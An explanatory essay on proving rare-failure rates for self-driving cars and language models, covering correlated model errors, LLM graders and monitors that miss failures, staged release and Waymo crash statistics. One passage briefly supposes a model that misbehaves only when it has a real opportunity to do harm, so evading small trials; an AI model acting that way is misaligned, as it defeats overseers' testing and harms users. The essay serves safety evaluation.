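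| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in the test | Almost certainly all, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The second car has had about 1,000 successful repairs and is 1% safer.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, work out how much the number of faults matters. A fault with rate λ survives a test of length t with probability e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate afterwards. This is largest when λ = 1/t, because more frequent faults would probably have appeared and rarer ones do less harm. With N faults and perfect repairs, the expected rate is therefore at most

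N / (et)

where e is 2.718. For 100 kinds and a billion miles, this guarantees an expected rate of no more than one surprise per 27 million miles. For 100,000 kinds, the guarantee is one per 27,000 miles, which is worse than the rate before testing and so of no use. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely rare faults, testing and fixing change nothing.

A developer can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cars apart. In the first, almost no kind of surprise appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 990 new surprises per billion miles, which is the correct rate after the fixes. Both estimates need a test long enough to show many surprises. After a test with no failures, or only two or three, the developer can't tell whether the car has a few faults or a hundred thousand. The same uncertainty about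 unseen failures remains when importance sampling misses a failure region or a tail forecast lacks a risky group.

### One safeguard for many kinds

If there are too many kinds of failure to fix one at a time, a developer can add a safeguard that works regardless of the kind. Koopman proposes a simple "checker" written as conventional software, much like the safety subsystem in the conservative Bayesian case for self-driving cars. The checker triggers a safety response when the vehicle leaves a set of states that are definitely safe, whatever the cause. For the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a safeguard that caught nine in ten surprises would raise the distance between unsafe surprises from one million miles to ten million.

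The evidence that safeguards achieve this is thin. Koopman's talk gives a design argument without a measured success rate. In a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points to robotaxi companies, which found that they couldn't collect data on every unusual situation and now rely on remote human assistants for many of them. This is good evidence that a general safeguard helps, but it doesn't show how many dangerous situations get past it. For remote assistance to work, the car must recognise that it needs help, and the assistant must then understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and make the right decision. Koopman considers the first step far from solved because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) already named detecting surprise as a requirement.

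Developers can partly measure how well a safeguard handles unseen kinds of failure by hiding some known failure modes from the people who build it, then testing it on those modes. If it catches 29 out of 29 chosen at random, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of modes of that sort. But testing finds common modes first, and a safeguard may do worse on rarer ones.

### Many samples, few prompts

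Testers of language models often sample many answers to each prompt, and those answers are linked. Suppose a tester takes 100 samples from each of 100 prompts, and the correlation between the outcomes (pass or fail) of two answers to the same prompt is 0.5. The effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision, is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 198

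where N is the number of samples, m the number per prompt and ρ the correlation. If none of the samples fails, the upper bound is about 3/198, or 1.5%, fifty times the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

The 1.5% comes from the worst pattern with a correlation of about 0.5, in which a few bad prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. A hundred samples from a bad prompt would almost certainly include a failure, so a test with no failures amounts to finding 100 good prompts. By the rule of three, up to 3% of prompts could still be bad, and since those fail half the time, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. If elicitation probabilities vary more smoothly between prompts, following a beta distribution, the bound is about 0.6%.

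More samples per prompt would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.5, or 200. Drawing 10,000 prompts independently and taking one sample from each would give an effective sample size of 10,000.

### Failures with a common cause

The copies of a deployed model are also linked because they share the same weights, so a wording that defeats one copy's safety training defeats it in all of them. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes them arrive together. Koopman gives the example of a power outage that leaves many robotaxis needing remote assistance at once. A remote staff large enough for an ordinary day could then be far too small, so the outage could disable this safeguard as well as the cars.

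Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it undermines any claim that relies on one system catching another's mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three programs that vote once a second and are each wrong one time in a million. The chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 if they don't.

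For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for pairs of open-weight models that judge whether claims are true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. At error rates this high, much of the overlap would occur even if the errors were independent.

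When failures are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation between the models. If two models each fail once in a million uses, the probability that both fail on the same use is 10^−12 if their failures are independent, but about 2.6 × 10^−7 if the correlation is 0.26. Adding the second model then makes an undetected failure about four times rarer, instead of the million times that independence would give. Nobody has measured whether correlations found at error rates of 10% or more also hold at one in a million, but assuming independence means assuming that they nearly vanish.

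Most recent evidence goes against that assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and finds that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

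Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as if the failures were independent. These figures fit a case where all three fail together on a quarter of the questions and exactly one fails on each of the rest. They also fit a case where exactly two fail on three quarters of the questions and none fail on the rest, so the three never all fail together.

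Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, finds this gap in practice. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. Chen attributes the excess to problems that are hard for every model at once. Part of it could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model that solved the problem look wrong. The question format also affects how often all models fail together. On multiple-choice graduate science questions, there was no question that every model missed, but when Chen removed the options, all the models missed the same 10 of 79.

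### When the grader is wrong

People can't read millions of answers, so a language model, the grader, usually decides which ones are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Out of a million answers, it flags 10 real failures and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 99% of the flags are false and the measured failure rate is about 100 times the true one.

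The usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for screening tests, needs two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity s is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity c is the share of harmless answers it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives, if the true failure rate is p, the flagged rate is

f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

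p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model graders. The paper estimates s and c from answers with known labels and uses a confidence interval that accounts for the error in both.

The correction works for common failures but becomes unreliable for rare ones, because it subtracts the grader's false-alarm rate from a flagged rate that is nearly the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others (3.2%). If it flags less than 3.2% of a new set, the corrected rate falls below zero, and the study reports it as zero. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since the results on the 94 pairs are consistent with any rate from about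 0.7% to 9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports three of four corrected rates below zero for a data set where the specificity was estimated from three labels.

More labels would help, but many would be needed. In the example with a true rate of one in 100,000, suppose we want to estimate that rate with a relative error of 50%. Measuring the false-alarm rate alone would then take about 40 million answers already known to be harmless.

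Another correction, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in a sample labelled by people and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's flag rates on that sample and on the full test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with the Rogan-Gladen method. For a failure this rare, a sample of 1,000 labelled answers would have a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimate would be only the adjustment. The same paper notes that testers can reuse a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity on a new model only if the grader makes the same errors on that model's answers.

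Adding graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-sample-size formula the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous questions explain only part of this, since the panel was still equivalent to just 2.7 judges on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. If two graders each wrongly flag one answer in 1,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both will wrongly flag about 390 answers in a million, compared with one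 in a million if their errors were independent.

The practical remedy for false alarms is to have people check every flag. A thousand flags per million answers is manageable, and checking them removes the false ones without any estimate of specificity.

Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody looks at the answers the grader passed. If the grader catches a share s of failures, the chance that it flags none in n queries is (1 − sp)^n, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes

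3 / (ns)

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring AI agents in production caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If s, the share of failures the judge catches, is 0.2, a test of 10,000 queries with no flags bounds the failure rate at 0.15%, instead of the 0.03% for a judge that catches every failure. The true s could differ from 0.2 because the reported fifth is a share of patterns, not of individual failures. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative, which is true if s is unknown, but a tester who can defend a minimum value for s can still bound the failure rate.

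Testers can estimate s by planting known failures among the answers. If the grader catches 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of failures of that sort. It may still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no known answers. Two graders each judge a claim and its opposite, and if both graders accept both statements, they share an error. Applied to the models' written judgements, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. In the rest, both graders were consistently wrong, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

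A tester can avoid assuming anything about s by having people review a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. If they review u answers and find no failures, missed failures make up at most about 3/u of all passed answers. With 3,000 reviewed answers, this bound is about 0.1%, regardless of how many answers the grader passed.

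## Deciding on release when the bound is too loose

A developer's bound may be a thousand times higher than the failure rate it wants to claim. Aircraft makers always face this problem. An airliner type may make 100 million to a billion flights over its life, but only about a thousand in testing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators can't get evidence about the whole lifetime before certification and don't need it. They need enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

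### How fast exposure may grow

Bishop and colleagues turned this idea into "confidence bootstrapping", a method for self-driving cars. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead. The operator then uses that bound to set the size of each stage.

A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose an assessor believes with probability P that a design has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails at an unknown rate q per flight. After r flights without a failure, the chance that the next n flights also go well is

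[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^r]

The assessor uses whichever q makes this lowest. A high failure rate would probably have shown up already, and a very low one would do little harm in the next n flights, so the worst q lies in between. The lowest value depends almost entirely on P and the ratio n/r. The table uses P = 0.9 and shows what it takes to get from 1,000 flights to 100 million.

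| Size of each stage, compared with all flights so far | Highest chance of a failure in the stage | Highest expected number of failures in the stage | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% | 0.004 | 121 |
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.04 | 17 |
| Ten times | 7.3% | 0.4 | 5 |
| All at once | 10% | 3,900 | 1 |

If each stage lasts six months and doubles the record, the process takes eight and a half years. The chance of a failure never exceeds 10%, because the assessor is 90% sure that there is no fault. But the expected number of failures keeps growing with the size of the stage if nobody stops the stage early.

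With a staged release, a faulty model's first failure will probably come while the deployment is small, although the chance that it eventually fails is the same. Suppose a chatbot fails once in a million queries and its developer needs a day to notice and switch it off. A launch at a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 failures, while a first stage of a million queries a day would produce about one.

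The calculation can treat a period as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If monitors catch one failure in ten, r flights or queries count as only r/10. Doubling the record then carries a 7.3% risk instead of 2.6%, the same as a tenfold stage with perfect monitoring. This matters more for chatbots than for aircraft. A chatbot can go from a million queries to a billion in ten doublings, which could take weeks, but few of those answers get a careful check.

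The early users must also resemble the later ones. Attackers may ignore a product until it is popular, and a model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to do harm may not get one in a small trial. Even an ordinary expansion brings new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that moves to an area where difficult situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4% if the assessor ignores evidence from the old area. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it only to 89.9%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing.

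### Driverless taxis since the 2016 calculation

Driverless taxis are the largest trial of staged deployment for a learned system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024 it drove about 39 million across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million in total. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

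Forecasts that assumed a fixed fleet didn't account for this growth. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles. By June 2026, it was driving more than four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), over ten times as many as Koopman had assumed. But Waymo drove many of those miles after release, with paying customers in the cars, so they don't refute the argument that test-driving can't establish the death rate before release. Strigini draws the same distinction for airliners, noting that most types have turned out safe but that a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be an exception.

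For injuries, the difference from human drivers is now clear. These are Waymo's own figures up to June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, including in an analysis of 56.7 million miles.

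*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar result over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while people often didn't report real crashes to the police, so the researchers read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

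Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

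### Why deaths remain uncertain

Waymo and its critics agree that its cars have driven too few miles to support a conclusion about fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only 1.1 on average over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having none.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this is a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the 95% interval runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 524 million, so the true rate could be far above or far below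 the average.

The comparison also depends on how the human benchmark counts crashes. When two human drivers collide fatally, both are in a fatal crash, but an average based on deaths may count only one death. Waymo points out that comparing such an average with a count of its own crashed vehicles makes Waymo look worse. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, which count every driver involved and leave out freeways, human drivers were in a fatal crash once per 45 million miles. Waymo's rate, two crashes in 127 million miles, is slightly better.

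AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* reports a more confident estimate, by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Waymos are at least 3.2 times less likely than human drivers to have a fatal crash. The count of fatal crashes over 127 million miles can't support that figure. Human drivers would have been in only about 2.8 fatal crashes over that distance, so even if we exclude both of Waymo's because other people caused them, the resulting count of zero is just enough to suggest that Waymo is no worse.

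Serious injuries are an unreliable guide to the death rate, although the data on them are better, because deaths have probably fallen by less. If fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, the expected number in Waymo's 127 million miles would have been 0.14, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1%. Deaths may have fallen by less partly because careful driving does little to stop someone else from hitting the car at high speed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 recent crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown in front of another car and died.

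Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take around two billion miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need another eight years to reach that total, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the one Teoh and colleagues used is 1.49. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive. Neither benchmark describes a sober, attentive driver. The overall reduction is almost the same in both studies because their counts of Waymo's crashes also differ. In San Francisco, however, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 76% fewer.

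Waymo's cars also often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes across several operators and finds that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang compares the outcomes of crashes, not how often they occur. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen as much as crashes with injuries.

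Software updates are a more basic problem, because the 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the severity of the crashes being measured. At four million miles a week and Waymo's own benchmark, a new release with no serious-injury crashes could show a rate below the human one in under four weeks. For deaths, at one per 45 million miles, it would need 34 weeks without one, and a major update would probably arrive first.

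Critics also say that Waymo drives on easier roads. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, notes that most of its miles are on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Both studies removed freeways from the human data, which partly answers the objection. But 48% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The results therefore provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo has only recently begun to drive.

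Restricting a system to easy conditions works only if the system stays within them. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it wasn't cleared for freeways. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane, and a car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

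Staged deployment also requires the operator to publish both failures and exposure, such as miles driven. Waymo voluntarily releases its mileage, but other American operators release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate those operators' crash rates. David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

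### What safety standards ask for

Aviation sets a target of below 10^−9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, but does not apply it to software. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developing a program to a given level does not give it a failure rate. The developer must instead show that it followed a demanding process.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, sets four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a continuously operating system must have between 10^−9 and 10^−8 dangerous failures per hour. Annex D explains how to use the operating history of existing software to support such a claim. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's table, which requires three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*,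 give 300 million hours for a rate below 10^−8. Both figures come from the rule of three, but they differ because the annex applies it to the bottom of the range, 10^−9, while Ladkin and Littlewood apply it to the top, 10^−8.

The two pairs of authors disagree about whether such calculations make sense for software. Daniels and Tudor say that a program doesn't have the same chance of failing each time it runs. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also fear that companies will use long service records to win approval for software that met no development standard.

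Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics but object to how people use them. They describe a client who has recorded 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to "put in the numbers" and claim the second-highest level. They would refuse because the claim requires that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones and that every past failure was noticed. One rare input that switches the software into a maintenance mode could invalidate the record. In another case, developers were sure that their program didn't depend on GPS, but it stopped working soon after assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

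The leap-day example argues against careless sampling, but it doesn't show that failure rates are meaningless. The 35,040 hours were not drawn at random from the dates on which the program would run, and a test on randomly chosen dates could have found the fault. Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for identical inputs is also stricter than necessary if the tester can limit how much more common any input becomes. Separate chatbot conversations fit the statistics better than a flight computer does, because each conversation usually starts afresh. An agent that keeps files and memories for weeks is closer to the programs that worry Daniels and Tudor.

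Driving standards put more weight on the argument for safety. Salako and Muhammad summarise four of them:

- ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether people can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be.
- ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor that works as designed but misreads a scene.
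- ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to systems that use AI.
- UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence behind a company's safety claims.

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether a release is safe enough. It later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

### Whether to require a number

The argument for a numerical limit is that the risk exists whether or not anyone states it. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that if a safety function has a maximum allowed failure rate, the software that carries it out must have one too. A regulator who accepts a description of good practice instead of a number can't tell whether the remaining risk is one failure a year or a thousand a day.

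However, if no test can verify a limit, developers may be tempted to choose assumptions that let them meet it. In the earlier car example, raising the prior confidence from 80% to 95% removed the need for any test driving. A limit could also lead developers to focus on failures that are easy to count rather than those that matter more.

Requiring developers to publish the bound they can support, without prescribing its value, avoids much of this. Suppose a language model's developer samples 10,000 queries from recent traffic, finds no dangerous answers, and can defend a grader that catches at least 80% of them. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3/(10,000 × 0.8), or 0.0375%, which at ten million queries a day allows up to 3,750 dangerous answers daily. The bound makes clear that the test provides almost no evidence about one-in-a-million failures, which readers could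 miss if the developer reported only "no dangerous answers found". OpenAI goes a step further with its deployment simulations, forecasting rates before release and comparing them with real traffic afterwards.

A published bound also lets a regulator base the size of the next release stage on the evidence so far. A fixed limit is easier to justify when testing can show that a system meets it, as with a shutdown system that rarely needs to act or a model with few users.

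### When one failure is too many

Learning by exposure puts the first users at risk for the benefit of later ones, which Strigini raises as an ethical problem. For cars, there is a strong reason to accept some of that risk, because human drivers keep killing people while release is delayed. Strigini and Waymo both mention RAND research that favoured early adoption for this reason. The argument is weaker for a product that doesn't replace something dangerous, and for people who bear the risk without using the product.

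It also depends on the size of the worst failure. In the staging calculation, when P is close to 1, the highest expected number of failures in a stage is about

0.37 × (1 − P) × n/r

Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure that a model has no fault that would help someone start an epidemic, and each stage of the release doubles the model's record of use. The expected number of failures is then at most 0.00037 per stage. If one failure could kill a million people, this bound allows up to 370 expected deaths in every stage, including the first. Halving the size of the stages halves the bound but requires more stages.

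Staging, like Bishop's argument about fixing faults, doesn't help if the first failure is the catastrophe. It also helps little when every copy fails at once, because the operator has no chance to stop after the first failure. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A long record of safe individual trips reveals little about the risk of such an event.

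For failures like these, a developer must be confident that the model is safe enough before releasing it. The developer can remove the dangerous ability, block its use with an independently tested safeguard, or limit access to people it has vetted. If none of these makes the remaining doubt small enough given the possible harm, even a small first release is too risky.
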